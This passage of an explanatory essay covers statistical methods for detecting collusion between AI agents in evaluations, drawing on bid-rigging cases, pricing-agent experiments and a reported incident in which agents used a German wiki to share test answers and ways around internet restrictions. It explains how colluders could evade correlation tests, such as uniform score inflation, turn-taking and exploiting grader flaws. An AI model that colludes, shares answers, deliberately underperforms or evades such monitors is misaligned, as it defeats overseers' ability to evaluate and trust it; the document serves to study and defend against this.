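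This works perfectly only if the chatbot always gives the same answer. If its answers vary and each worker asks it separately, the one answer the operator gets is a noisy guide to the chatbot's usual answer, just as a single reference agent is to a task's difficulty. Some correlation between the copiers then remains, though less if the operator asks several times and uses the majority answer.

Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in two sets of subjective labels and five language models, whose answers usually remained correlated after conditioning. Human answers remained more strongly correlated, but only if the operator sampled the same model that the workers used. This difference is enough to identify workers who answer some questions honestly and copy or guess on the rest. Workers who first form their own view and then combine it with the chatbot's answer are harder to catch, and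 Zhang and colleagues warn that detecting them may require checking many answers against the truth.

Zhang and colleagues treat the agreement that remains after conditioning on the chatbot as a sign of honest effort. An operator looking for collusion can't assume this, because two workers who exchanged answers in private would produce the same agreement. Conditioning removes one innocent explanation for the agreement but doesn't show what caused the rest. Similarly, if AI agents consult a common tool, an operator who has the tool's outputs can condition on them but still has to explain any agreement that remains.

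### A baseline for each lineage

An operator who uses unrelated models to estimate how often honest models agree will falsely accuse many related ones. Suppose the operator expects two honest models to give the same wrong answer on 40 percent of the questions both get wrong, the figure for unrelated models on HuggingFace, and sets a cut-off that would flag about one such pair in 1,000. For a pair that both get 200 questions wrong, the cut-off is 102 identical answers. Two honest models with the same developer and architecture, which agree on 54 percent, would reach that cut-off about 82 percent of the time, assuming their answers to different questions are independent.

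The baseline therefore has to come from agents that are known to be honest and have the same lineage as the suspects. They should also have the same prompts, tools and sampling settings, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest matching accuracy too. The operator can make such agents by running copies that cannot communicate. Other models from the same company are not an adequate substitute, because a common developer explains only a small part of the similarity.

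Matching agents by lineage requires knowing their lineage, which developers often don't disclose. Kim and colleagues could find the base architecture of the open models on HuggingFace but not of many proprietary ones. Even a model's name may not identify it exactly. The participants in Ding's main study did not record which versions of GPT-4.1 they used, and nobody can now recover that information.

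Similarities in writing can help identify models that may be related. Tieman and Markou collected 50 responses from each of their 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much better two models' responses compress together than separately, which indicates how much the texts have in common. After adjusting for the mix of characters in the text, they found that pairs with more distinct writing had fewer identical errors on the benchmarks. The rank correlation was −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning, with a 95 percent interval from −0.31 to −0.12, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. This correlation is too weak to set the honest baseline for a particular pair.

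If the suspects' lineage remains unknown, the operator can protect honest agents by assuming that the suspects are as closely related as any two models might be, but the test then loses most of its power. Text-unicorn and Palmyra, for example, disagree on only about four of their 3,100 shared errors. With that pair as the baseline, an agent that copied every answer would differ only in having no disagreements.

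## Collusion without extra correlation, and coordination without communication

Comparing scores with a sound baseline for honest agents can detect colluders only if their scores are more correlated than the baseline predicts. Colluders can raise their scores by a rule that leaves the correlation unchanged, or take turns succeeding, which lowers it. Agents can also coordinate without communicating, and it is unclear whether such coordination counts as collusion.

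### Raising every score by one rule

Correlation depends only on how each agent's scores vary around their own average. Adding ten points to all of an agent's scores also raises its average by ten, so the deviations don't change. Multiplying all the scores by 1.1 scales the top and bottom of the Pearson formula equally, so the factor cancels. If A and B mark each other's work and agree to add ten points to every mark, both gain an advantage without changing their correlation, unless some marks hit the maximum. Removing agent effects doesn't expose the scheme either, because the extra points look like ability.

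If only the two colluders multiply their scores by the same factor, they leave a faint trace. Suppose the task effects have three times the variance of the noise, so that honest scores correlate at 0.75. After the operator subtracts the average of a large honest group, A's and B's residuals each contain a tenth of the task effect. These residuals correlate at about 0.02, and the operator would need thousands of tasks to detect that.

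If everyone uses the same multiple, even that trace disappears, so the cartel that bids 1.1 times each competitive bid passes Bajari and Ye's tests. They conclude that bids can be inconsistent with competition but can never rule out collusion, because some collusive scheme will always meet every condition.

Collusion can lower the correlation between pass/fail scores. In the earlier example, honest agents passed easy tasks with probability 0.9 and hard ones with probability 0.1, and their scores correlated at 0.64. Suppose A finds a flaw in the grading software and tells B. Exploiting it turns a random half of each agent's failures into passes, independently for the two agents. Each agent then passes easy tasks with probability 0.95 and hard ones with probability 0.55. Their average pass rate rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but their correlation falls to 0.21 because the gap in pass rates between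 easy and hard tasks is smaller.

### Taking turns

Colluders who take turns failing make their scores less alike. Suppose the operator rewards only the best agent on each task, and A and B agree in advance which of them will deliberately fail each task to save effort. On the same easy and hard tasks, they never both pass, and their scores correlate at −0.33. If they take turns on only 30 percent of the tasks, the correlation is 0.44. An operator looking for unusually high correlations would take either result as a sign that the agents are honest.

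The operator could also flag unusually low correlations, but honest specialists produce those too. If A passes 80 percent of law tasks and 20 percent of mathematics tasks, and B does the reverse, their scores correlate at −0.36 on an equal mix of the two.

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models similarly divided a simulated market between them without communicating directly. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that each firm withdrew from the product its rival could make more cheaply. Each firm's output alone would look like sensible specialisation.

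### The Ticino road cartel

Imhof (2017), in *Econometric Tests to Detect Bid-rigging Cartels*, applied Bajari and Ye's tests to a cartel that had rigged every contract. From 1999 to April 2005, all the road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino attended compulsory weekly meetings. They chose a winner for each contract, mainly by free capacity, location and specialisation. They also agreed on the winner's price and the higher "cover bids" the others would submit. When the cartel ended, prices fell to 25 to 30 percent below the engineers' estimates.

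Those estimates had gradually come to reflect the cartel's inflated prices, so Imhof advises against using them to adjust the bids. Difficulty ratings for an evaluation have the same weakness if the raters learn from colluders' past results.

Imhof instead used a regression with effects for each contract and each firm, along with measures of distance and capacity. He tested 133 pairs of firms that had bid together at least five times. The independence test did not reject competition for 89 percent of the pairs, and the exchangeability test did not reject it for 68 percent. The table shows the share of pairs that failed each test at the 5 percent level.

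| Contracts compared | Failed independence | Failed exchangeability |
|---|---|---|
| All, during the cartel | 11% | 32% |
| Neither firm won, during the cartel | 15% | 20% |
| One of the two firms won, during the cartel | 69% | Not tested |
| All, after the cartel | 15% | 9% |

On the full set of contracts, the independence test flagged a slightly smaller share of pairs during the cartel than after it. The test flagged most pairs only when Imhof limited it to contracts that one of the two firms had won. It then flagged 24 of 35 pairs, all with negative correlations.

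Firms 9 and 15 show why the choice of contracts mattered. They bid together 62 times, and their residuals correlated at only −0.06 because two opposite patterns cancelled out. In 50 of those contracts, both submitted cover bids for a third firm, and the correlation was +0.35. In the other 12, one of them was the designated winner and the other covered for it. The winner bid low and the other firm bid high, so each firm's residual was low when the other's was high, and the correlation was −0.89.

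The 69 percent is weaker evidence than it looks because honest bids also correlate negatively in this subset. In every contract that one of two firms won, one of their bids is the lowest of all and the other is usually nearer the average. With six bidders, the median in Imhof's data, independent and normally distributed bids correlate at about −0.40 in such contracts, and at about −0.64 after each contract's average is subtracted. Imhof tested the correlations against zero and did not report the same subset for the years after the cartel. The 24 correlations ranged from −0.68 to −0.98, so the cartel may well have strengthened the pattern, but the failure rate doesn't show by how much. An operator who compares two agents only on tasks where one of them came first needs a baseline from honest agents on tasks selected the same way.

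The cartel's members considered capacity and distance when they chose a winner, and the regression uses the same factors to predict competitive bids. This may be why the cartel passed the tests on all contracts. Colluding agents that give each task to whichever of them is best at it would similarly resemble honest specialists.

A simpler measure, the coefficient of variation, worked better in Ticino. It is the standard deviation of the bids for a contract divided by their average, and it was clearly lower during the cartel because the cover bids were close together. Combined with a second measure of the spacing between bids, it flagged 82 percent of the cartel's contracts. But multiplying every bid by 1.1 leaves the coefficient unchanged, so this screen would also miss Bajari and Ye's hypothetical cartel.

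### Narrow winners and narrow losers

A cartel whose members take turns winning can leave evidence in which firms win close auctions. Honest firms can also take turns winning, because a firm with a full order book has higher costs and so bids higher. *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2022) separates the two explanations by comparing firms that barely won with firms that barely lost.

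Let D(b) be the probability that a firm wins with a bid of b. Suppose its bid ends up within a small amount ε of its best rival's. The probability that it won is then

[D(b) − D(b + ε)] / [D(b − ε) − D(b + ε)]

If D falls smoothly as the bid rises, the numerator is about half the denominator, so the probability is about one half. Busy firms may lose more contests overall, but under competition they should win about half of the very close ones, as idle firms should. The test therefore checks whether the average backlog of work jumps between narrow losers and narrow winners. It can also check for a jump in incumbency, meaning having won the same contract last time.

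Kawai and colleagues first applied the test to school milk contracts in Ohio, where three dairies faced charges of reserving each contract for its incumbent. Incumbents won about 86 percent of the contracts on which only the accused dairies bid, excluding two years when the cartel broke down, and 81 percent of those on which none of them bid. These overall rates hardly distinguish the dairies from other firms. In the first group, however, narrow winners were 38 percentage points more likely than narrow losers to be incumbents. The standard error is 18 points, so the true gap could be small or very large. In the second group, the gap was 7 points and consistent with zero.

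Kawai and colleagues then examined about 11,000 construction auctions in the Tohoku region of Japan, where nobody had faced charges. Narrow losers had backlogs 0.14 standard deviations larger than those of narrow winners. The gap was 0.24 among high bids, where they expected more collusion, and close to zero among low bids. The incumbency results fit that expectation less well. Narrow winners were more likely to be incumbents in both groups, but the gap was larger among low bids (32 percentage points compared with 26), though that estimate rests on only 488 bids.

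An operator could use the same comparison when agents compete for a reward on each task and receive finely graded scores. If the most recent winner keeps narrowly losing the next contest, chance is a poor explanation, however correlated the agents' scores are. It won't work with pass/fail scores, because they have no narrow wins.

It also needs close contests, which a cartel may avoid. In Ticino the winning bid was typically about 5 percent below the cover bids. Such a gap can itself be suspicious, because a firm that regularly wins by a wide margin could charge more and still win. *Missing Bids* takes its name from this shortage of close losing bids. Kawai and colleagues regard all such screens as a guide to where to investigate, not as a substitute for testimony or records of communication.

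### High prices without a message

Economists have studied coordination without messages most closely in simulated markets. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two pricing programs compete repeatedly using Q-learning, a method that estimates each action's long-run earnings by trial and error. Lee reports that the programs settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. They also learned to punish a rival that cut its price and then return to the high price, a pattern economists regard as the mark of tacit collusion.

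Later researchers have disputed this reading. Lee cites work that attributes similar prices to programs exploring too few alternatives, and other work that attributes them to the structure of the learning rule. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) give an example using a simple learning rule called UCB, which balances trying new prices against repeating profitable ones. Two UCB sellers kept their prices at 93 percent of the way from cost to the maximum allowed, although each learned only from its own profits and could neither represent nor threaten its rival. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) similarly reports that high prices can arise when one seller uses a standard learning algorithm and the other simply responds nearly optimally.

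Language models reach high prices with less training. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that Fish and colleagues study "autonomous algorithmic collusion", in which algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to collude. Their GPT-4 sellers soon reached such prices under a plain instruction to maximise long-run profit. How far prices rose depended on seemingly harmless details of the prompt.

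Lee extended the experiment to four sellers and four models, each the cheapest its company offered. The sellers set prices for 200 rounds. They could see one another's past prices but could not send messages, and the prompt did not mention coordination. With a cost of 1.00, the competitive price was 1.33 and the price that would maximise joint profit was 2.05. A seller that cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others held theirs would raise its own profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and reduce each rival's from 0.20 to 0.08. Lee measured collusion as

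(average profit − competitive profit) / (joint-maximum profit − competitive profit)

Markets with four Claude sellers reached 79 percent on this measure and those with four Gemini sellers 72 percent, compared with 24 percent for DeepSeek. GPT sellers gained nothing because their prices drifted so high that they lost customers.

Sellers didn't need a shared lineage to keep prices high. Mixed markets as a group were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones, although markets with one seller of each model were significantly less collusive. Other differences between sellers may matter more. In the theoretical model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), collusion is harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than another, because the less patient agent gains more from an immediate price cut.

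Bichler and colleagues found that how a seller deploys a model also affects whether prices stay high. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that saw a summary of past results and set probabilities over prices only every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price. An audit that covers only the model and the prompt would therefore miss part of the cause of high prices.

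Correlation would be a poor way to detect any of this. If four sellers all hold their prices at 2.00 for a hundred rounds, the correlation between their prices is undefined because none of the prices varies. The evidence is the price level, which Lee could judge only because the experiment specified costs and demand, which determine the competitive price.

### Identical agents that reason to the same choice

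Two copies of one model might coordinate without even seeing each other's past choices. Suppose they compete for a bonus worth 10, which goes to the higher scorer or is split if they tie, and working hard reduces an agent's payoff by 3. If both work hard, each ends up with 2. If both coast, each gets 5. If only one works hard, it gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other does, an agent does better by working hard. But each copy may reason that an identical agent facing the same choice will choose the same way, so the only possible results are 5 each or 2 each. If so, both coast, and the operator doesn't get their best work. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

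The case against calling this collusion is that the copies did not communicate and could not influence each other. Two calculators that give the same answer have not conspired, and the copies' common training explains their matching choices just as it explains their matching mistakes. If this counts as collusion, an operator might be said to create a conspiracy just by running two copies of a model.

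One reason to call it collusion is that each copy coasts only because it counts on the other to coast, whereas calculators don't rely on each other in this way. Another is that the copies get what an explicit agreement would have given them. Exchanging messages would add nothing, because both can already work out the plan.

The second argument is stronger if collusion requires coordination but not communication. It applies only when each copy makes its choice because of what it expects the other to do. Two copies that coast because both misread the scoring rule have not coordinated, although their scores may be identical. The agents' written reasons may help distinguish these cases, but Lee treats the sellers' written plans only as description, because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

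An explicit agreement is easier to recognise. Zeng and Rudzicz offered secret tools to consenting pairs, and GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of secret strategic hints. But it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97 percent of the time, and Claude always refused, so only 3 percent of the offers led to an alliance. The record of offers and replies shows which models were willing to collude and which pairs agreed to.

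### Parallel conduct in antitrust law

Because US law against cartels requires an agreement, American courts have long had to decide whether similar behaviour proves one.

In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), a cinema in suburban Baltimore sued several film distributors that had each refused to supply it with new releases. Each distributor had business reasons to prefer city-centre cinemas. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict in the distributors' favour and said it had never treated parallel behaviour as conclusive proof of agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories and to obstruct new competitors. The Court dismissed the case before the customers could demand internal documents, because each company had its own reasons to act as it did. The Court held that a complaint must contain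 facts that suggest an agreement, and that parallel conduct is not enough if independent decisions could explain it.

Courts therefore look for "plus factors", meaning further evidence that makes independent action less likely. Typical examples are a motive to conspire, signs of communication, and conduct that would hurt a firm if its rivals did not do the same. By this standard, two agents that fail the same tasks show only parallel conduct. It would be closer to a plus factor if they deliberately failed tasks that would have earned each of them a reward.

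However, conduct that benefits a participant only if others join in is an ambiguous sign of collusion. Neighbouring petrol stations can follow each other's prices without having agreed to do so, and the copies that coast may likewise have no agreement. Without further evidence, a court would probably find no agreement between firms that behaved this way, but that doesn't determine what an evaluation's operator should do.

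The main objection to the legal approach is that customers pay the same high price whether sellers agreed on it or learned to match each other. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, but consider high prices from language-model sellers a serious concern for competition authorities. Lee's results also make blame harder to assign. In the mixed markets, Gemini did most to raise prices but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, so a rule aimed at whoever raised the price would miss the sellers that profited most.

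The objection is persuasive about precautions but not about accusations. An operator who needs two independent opinions can replace one of two copies with a different model without deciding whether the copies colluded, because their agreement is of little use either way. But the operator needs a reason to think the copies coordinated before accusing them or penalising their developer. Otherwise, it will punish agents that merely share a mistake.

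## How many honest pairs a test will accuse

An operator with 100 agents has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs to compare. Suppose five of these pairs collude, and the operator's test has 80 percent power and a 1 percent false positive rate. On average, the test will flag four of the colluding pairs and about 49 of the 4,945 honest ones, so only about 7.5 percent of the flagged pairs collude.

Likelihood ratios lead to the same result. A flag is 80 times as probable for a colluding pair as for an honest one (0.80/0.01), but there are 989 honest pairs for every colluding pair, so the odds are still about 12 to 1 that a flagged pair is honest. To be 90 percent sure of collusion, the operator would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8,900.

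These figures depend on the base rate, the share of pairs that collude, which the operator rarely knows. If 500 pairs colluded, the same test would flag 400 of them and about 45 honest pairs, so 90 percent of the flags would be correct. If the operator tests a single pair after a tip that puts the probability of collusion at 50 percent, a flag raises it to about 99 percent. A flag is therefore much stronger evidence against a pair the operator already had reason to suspect than against one found in a search.

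Searching also turns up pairs that look alike by chance. Over 100 tasks, the most similar of 4,950 honest pairs will typically have a residual correlation of about 0.36, even if the true correlation is zero for every pair. That is higher than the correlation expected when one agent copies 30 percent of its results from another. Testing this pair on the same scores would be a mistake, because the operator chose it for its high correlation on those scores. The operator could instead search for suspects on half of the tasks and test them on the other half.

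### Correcting for the number of pairs

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of any false flag by the number of tests. To keep the chance of flagging even one honest pair below 5 percent, the operator flags only pairs with a p-value below 0.05/4,950, or about 0.00001.

Some answer-copying indices require twice as many tests. Romero and colleagues point out that a conditional index, which takes one person's answers as fixed and tests whether the other copied them, may find that A copied from B but not that B copied from A. An operator who doesn't know which agent might have copied must run 9,900 tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.000005.

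A stricter threshold reduces the test's power to detect collusion. The table below assumes that the test statistic is normally distributed and that collusion is just strong enough to give 80 percent power at the 1 percent threshold.

| Threshold for each pair | Colluding pairs flagged (of 5) | Honest pairs flagged (of 4,945) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.7 | 247 | 2% |
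| 1% | 4.0 | 49 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 2.7 | 4.9 | 35% |
| 0.01% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.001% (Bonferroni) | 0.7 | 0.05 | 93% |

At the Bonferroni threshold, the operator will usually find at most one of the five colluding pairs. Restoring 80 percent power takes about 2.6 times as many tasks. For example, if one agent copies 30 percent of its results on equally hard tasks, the operator needs about 280 tasks instead of 110. Romero and colleagues likewise warn that testing many hypotheses at once often leaves little power. They treat an index only as a way to flag pairs, because two people can always give the same answers by chance.

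An operator who can tolerate some false flags may prefer to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that fall on honest pairs. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard procedure in 1995. With a limit of 10 percent, it works as follows:

1. Calculate a p-value for each pair and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.10/4,950, or about 0.00002, the second smallest with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on.
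3. Find the last p-value on the list that is within its limit, and flag that pair and every pair before it.

Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.000004, 0.000015, 0.00005, 0.00007 and 0.0003. The fourth is below its limit of about 0.00008, but the fifth exceeds its limit of 0.0001. If all later p-values also exceed their limits, the procedure flags four pairs. Bonferroni would flag only the first.

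The procedure helps most when many pairs collude, because each suspicious pair loosens the limit for the next. With five colluding pairs of the strength assumed in the table, it detects about 20 percent of them, compared with 14 percent for Bonferroni. With 500, it detects about 78 percent. Its guarantee applies to the list of flags on average, so the evidence against the last pair on the list may be much weaker than the evidence against the first. A 10 percent error rate may be acceptable for choosing which pairs to investigate but is high for deciding which to punish.

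### Pairs that share an agent

The 4,950 pairs are not independent evidence, because each agent belongs to 99 of them. Suppose B and C are honest copies of one model, their residuals correlate at 0.81, and A is unrelated to both. If A's residuals happen to correlate with B's on a particular set of tasks, they will probably correlate with C's too. Over many sets of tasks, the measured correlation between A and B would correlate at about 0.81 with the one between A and C.

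False flags therefore tend to come in clusters. Evaluations at the 1 percent threshold still produce 49 on average, but one may produce only a few and another hundreds. An operator who sees a dozen flags against A might take them as a dozen separate reasons for suspicion when they all come from one coincidence.

Real copying can similarly produce correlations between agents that never copied from each other. If A and C each correlate with B at 0.9, then A and C must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more, even if they have never exchanged anything. A test can therefore flag more pairs than actually coordinated.

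Bonferroni's guarantee holds however the tests depend on one another. The usual guarantee for Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. A stricter version works under any dependence, but with 4,950 pairs it divides each p-value limit by about nine. All three corrections assume that the p-values are correct.

### Why more tasks do not cure a wrong baseline

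When two agents' residuals are unrelated, their measured correlation over n tasks has a standard error of about 1/√n. Suppose every honest pair has a true residual correlation of 0.05 that the operator's model does not account for. Shared lineage or imperfect difficulty labels could cause this. In the earlier example, labelling tasks by the majority result of five reference agents left a correlation of 0.06.

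With 100 tasks, the standard error is 0.1, so a correlation of 0.05 is half a standard error from zero. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error is 0.01, and the same correlation is five standard errors from zero. A typical honest pair then has a p-value of about 0.0000003, well below the Bonferroni threshold.

| Tasks | Distance from zero, in standard errors | Honest pairs flagged at 1% | Honest pairs flagged with Bonferroni |
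|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 170 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1,130 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 4,930 | 3,800 |

Adding tasks makes the test flag more honest pairs. It reduces random error in the measured correlation, but the test still compares that correlation with zero, which is the wrong baseline.

The null model behind a p-value assumes that the agents did not collude, that the operator has estimated task difficulty correctly, and that nothing else makes the agents' scores alike. A tiny p-value is good evidence that at least one of these assumptions is false, but it doesn't show which.

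Suppose the operator measures a residual correlation of 0.05 over 10,000 equally hard tasks. This result is about 270,000 times as probable if B copied 5 percent of A's results as it is if the agents' scores are independent. But it is just as probable if the agents are honest and share a weakness that produces a correlation of 0.05. The likelihood ratio between copying and a shared weakness is therefore 1, so even a highly significant correlation may provide no evidence of collusion.

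The size of the correlation is more informative than its p-value. Here the operator could report 0.05, with a 95 percent interval from 0.03 to 0.07, and compare it with pairs known to be honest. If those pairs range up to 0.08, this pair is not unusual. The operator could also test whether a correlation exceeds 0.08 instead of whether it exceeds zero. More tasks would then make it easier to distinguish a pair at 0.30 from a pair at 0.05. The test will still flag an honest pair that is more alike than any in the comparison group.

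### What to shuffle

A permutation test builds its null distribution by shuffling part of the data many times. The operator calculates a statistic, such as the correlation, on the original data and counts how often the shuffled data give a result at least as extreme. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by the number of shuffles plus one. For 4,950 pairs, the operator needs at least 98,999 shuffles per pair, because with fewer the p-value cannot reach the Bonferroni threshold.

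The shuffle should break any link created by collusion and preserve whatever honest agents have in common. Shuffling B's scores across all the tasks preserves B's total score but removes the link between B's scores and task difficulty. In the earlier example of 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, two honest agents' scores correlate at about 0.64. After the shuffle, B passes as many hard tasks as easy ones on average, so the shuffled correlations centre on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The real correlation is more than six standard deviations above that, so the test flags practically every honest pair.

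If the operator knows which tasks are easy, they can fix this by shuffling B's scores among the easy tasks and separately among the hard ones. This keeps B's number of passes in each class the same and removes only the task-by-task match with A, so the test in this example has the intended false positive rate. Related tasks, such as ten questions about one document, need to move as a block, because an agent that misreads the document may fail all ten.

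Another kind of shuffle works without difficulty labels. In the invented score table at the start, A passed task 3 and failed task 4, while B did the reverse. Swapping those results between A and B keeps each agent's total score and each task's number of passes the same. The operator can repeat such swaps across the whole table to produce thousands of random tables with the original totals. Under the Rasch model, every table with the same totals is equally probable if the agents are honest, so the operator can use these tables to estimate how similar A's and B's results should be.

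This method is reliable only if the Rasch model fits the scores of honest agents. It would wrongly flag the two strong agents in the earlier example, which do better than the others on easy tasks but no better on hard ones. It also doesn't preserve a shared weakness in one subject, since an exchange can move failures from law tasks to mathematics tasks.

### The wiki message board

The German wiki that Murtuza analysed is a useful test case because the agents left written evidence of coordination. Reuters broke the story in September 2026, after investigators found the activity in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised behaviour by AI agents. It named two of the investigators as Sydney Von Arx, head of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher.

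*OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks, sharing test answers and ways around their internet restrictions. According to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident and described it as misalignment, meaning the agents did not follow human intentions. Murtuza notes that the investigators do not know whether the agents' task was part of training or evaluation. The investigators also describe an agent that sacrificed its own performance to help another that had fallen behind, which could lower one score while raising the other.

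Murtuza's test shuffled the agents' names across the edits 2,000 times but kept the same list of pairs, each consisting of two edits to the same page within 24 hours. The first version failed because the list already excluded pairs in which one agent made both edits. Suppose a page has two edits by agent X and one by agent Y. The list includes only the two pairs that join X and Y, and both count as coordination. Shuffling the names can turn one of them into a pair with both edits by X but can never raise the count above two.

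This is why the p-value was 1/2,001, or about 0.0005, the smallest that 2,000 shuffles can produce. Murtuza noticed the error because the number of pairs from different agents equalled the total number of pairs. An operator could make a similar mistake with scores by selecting the tasks on which two agents agree and then testing whether they agree unusually often.

The corrected analysis kept pairs of edits by the same agent and had 27,162 pairs. Different agents made 24,052 of them, or 88.55 percent. Shuffling the names produced an even higher share, so a high share alone doesn't indicate coordination. Murtuza describes the 606 agents in this analysis as nearly equal in activity. If so, two edits chosen at random would come from different agents more than 99 percent of the time, and coordination could hardly raise the share above that.

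Murtuza attributes the surplus of same-agent pairs to agents that built long pages of links in single sessions. Shuffling names across the whole wiki breaks up these sessions, much as shuffling scores across tasks removes the relationship between scores and task difficulty. The surplus was significant at every minimum activity level Murtuza tried, but only because agents tend to keep working on a page they have started.

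This test missed many relayed messages. Of all revisions, 4,320 (31.6 percent) contained typical relay language, such as "relay", "confirmed" and references to rounds of the timed test. Murtuza's first search, for general words such as "message" and "reply", had found only 33.

A few busy pages could also have dominated the result. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of edits, so ten edits to a page in one day make 45 pairs and 1,000 edits make 499,500. Adding eight shared pages, including the wiki's front page, raised the number of candidate pairs from 27,162 to 556,513 and the share of pairs from different agents to 95.17 percent. Murtuza left these pages out of the test because almost every visitor edits them, whether or not they are coordinating. A score table can have a similar problem if it contains 20 versions of one task, because two agents that share a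 single quirk may then match 20 times.

Murtuza's single-author preprint covers one incident and identifies agents by their labels in the logs. If one agent posted under several names, its edits would look like the work of several agents. The test also measures the timing of edits, so it does not show whether the agents' scores were correlated. The lesson about baselines still applies to scores, because every permutation test compares the data with a shuffled version. If the shuffle removes a pattern that honest agents would also show, a significant result may reflect only that pattern.

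As an improvement, Murtuza suggests the Quadratic Assignment Procedure, which shuffles the agents' names while keeping each agent's relationships together. An operator could use it to test whether agents with access to the same message board have higher residual correlations than other agents. The operator would shuffle the names on the access list, so that all 99 of an agent's pairs moved together, which would account for the dependence between pairs that share an agent. But if the agents with access also shared a base model, the operator could still mistake the effect of that model for collusion.

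## What evidence beyond scores can separate the explanations

Suppose the scores of agents A and B correlate at 0.92. Hard tasks, a common base model, a leaked answer key, permitted teamwork and collusion could each produce that figure. More scores from the same conditions won't distinguish these causes. But an operator who controls the evaluation can change the conditions, and may also be able to examine the agents' messages, the effects of their choices and their models' internals.

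### Shared tasks and shared lineage

To rule out shared tasks and shared lineage, the operator can compare the correlation between A's and B's scores when they can communicate and when they can't. The operator randomly splits 800 tasks into two sets of 400. A and B work in isolation on one set. On the other, they have the same prompts and tools but can communicate. Task difficulty and common training make the agents alike in both conditions, and random assignment gives both conditions the same mix of tasks on average. If the correlations differ by more than chance would produce, communication caused the difference.

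Suppose the correlation is 0.80 in isolation and 0.92 when the agents can communicate. Fisher's transformation turns a correlation into a quantity z whose standard error depends only on the number of tasks, n:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

Under Fisher's z-transformation, the two correlations become 1.099 and 1.589. The difference is 0.490, with a standard error of √(2/397), or 0.071, so it is about 6.9 standard errors. The isolated runs provide a baseline for this pair, so the operator doesn't need to know how much of the 0.80 correlation comes from the tasks and how much from lineage.

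Fisher's formula assumes graded scores that roughly follow a normal distribution, and it can overstate the evidence from pass/fail scores. If each agent passes half the tasks, these correlations mean that the agents split on 40 of the isolated tasks and 16 of the connected ones. That gap is only about 3.3 standard errors. For pass/fail scores, the operator can use a bootstrap over tasks instead:

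1. Draw 400 tasks at random from the isolated condition, allowing repeats, and 400 from the connected condition in the same way.
2. Calculate the correlation in each sample and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and see whether the middle 95 percent of the differences excludes zero.

Testing closely related agents takes more tasks. In the earlier example of two copies of one model, the operator would need about 1,400 tasks in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise from 0.81 to 0.87 at the 5 percent significance level.

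The operator should compare average scores as well as correlations, because agents that tell each other about a flaw in the grading software can raise their scores while the correlation between those scores falls.

Rose and colleagues would ideally define collusion by this kind of comparison, so that agents collude only if removing their communication would stop the harmful action. They settle for the weaker criterion that the agents communicated and then acted harmfully, because a monitor often cannot rerun events without the messages. The operator of an evaluation can usually rerun the tasks without them.

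The comparison misses coordination that needs no contact. Agents that agreed to collude before the evaluation will do so in both conditions, and two copies may each make little effort in both because they expect the other to do the same. The comparison also fails if the isolated agents can still reach each other, for example through a public website, which is how the agents on the German wiki communicated. Finding no difference between the conditions is therefore weak evidence of innocence unless the operator has checked the isolation.

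A large difference does not prove collusion either. Contact also raises the correlation between agents that help each other in ways the rules allow. The channel may also change the agents' work by giving them more to read. The operator can measure that effect by adding a condition in which A and B each have a channel to an agent working on unrelated tasks. Agents may behave differently when they recognise a test, so neither correlation necessarily reflects their behaviour in ordinary use.

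### A leaked answer key

If the connected agents also have internet access, they may each find the same answer key, which would raise the correlation between their scores even though neither contacted the other. The operator can tell whether an agent copied from a key or from a partner by giving each agent a different version of the task.

Suppose a published question asks for the cost of 12 items at £35 each, and the operator changes the price to £45 for A and £55 for B. If B answers £660, that suggests it solved its own version. An answer of £540 suggests it came from A, and £420 suggests B recalled the published answer.

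| B's answer | Version it fits | Most natural explanation |
|---|---|---|
| £660 | B's own | B solved its task |
| £420 | The published question | B used a leaked key or remembered the answer |
| £540 | A's | B's answer came from A |

Shared lineage does not explain the last answer well. Two copies of one model may both make the same mistake, such as forgetting to multiply, but each will make it using its own numbers.

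An agent will sometimes give an answer that fits its partner's version by accident, and running it in isolation shows how often. Suppose B gives A's answer on one task in 200 when it works alone. If B does so on 4 of 40 tasks while connected to A, the probability of at least that many accidental matches is about one in 20,000.

This evidence would not be visible in a score table. B's copied answer is wrong for B's version of the task, so A passes and B fails, and the copying lowers the correlation between their scores.

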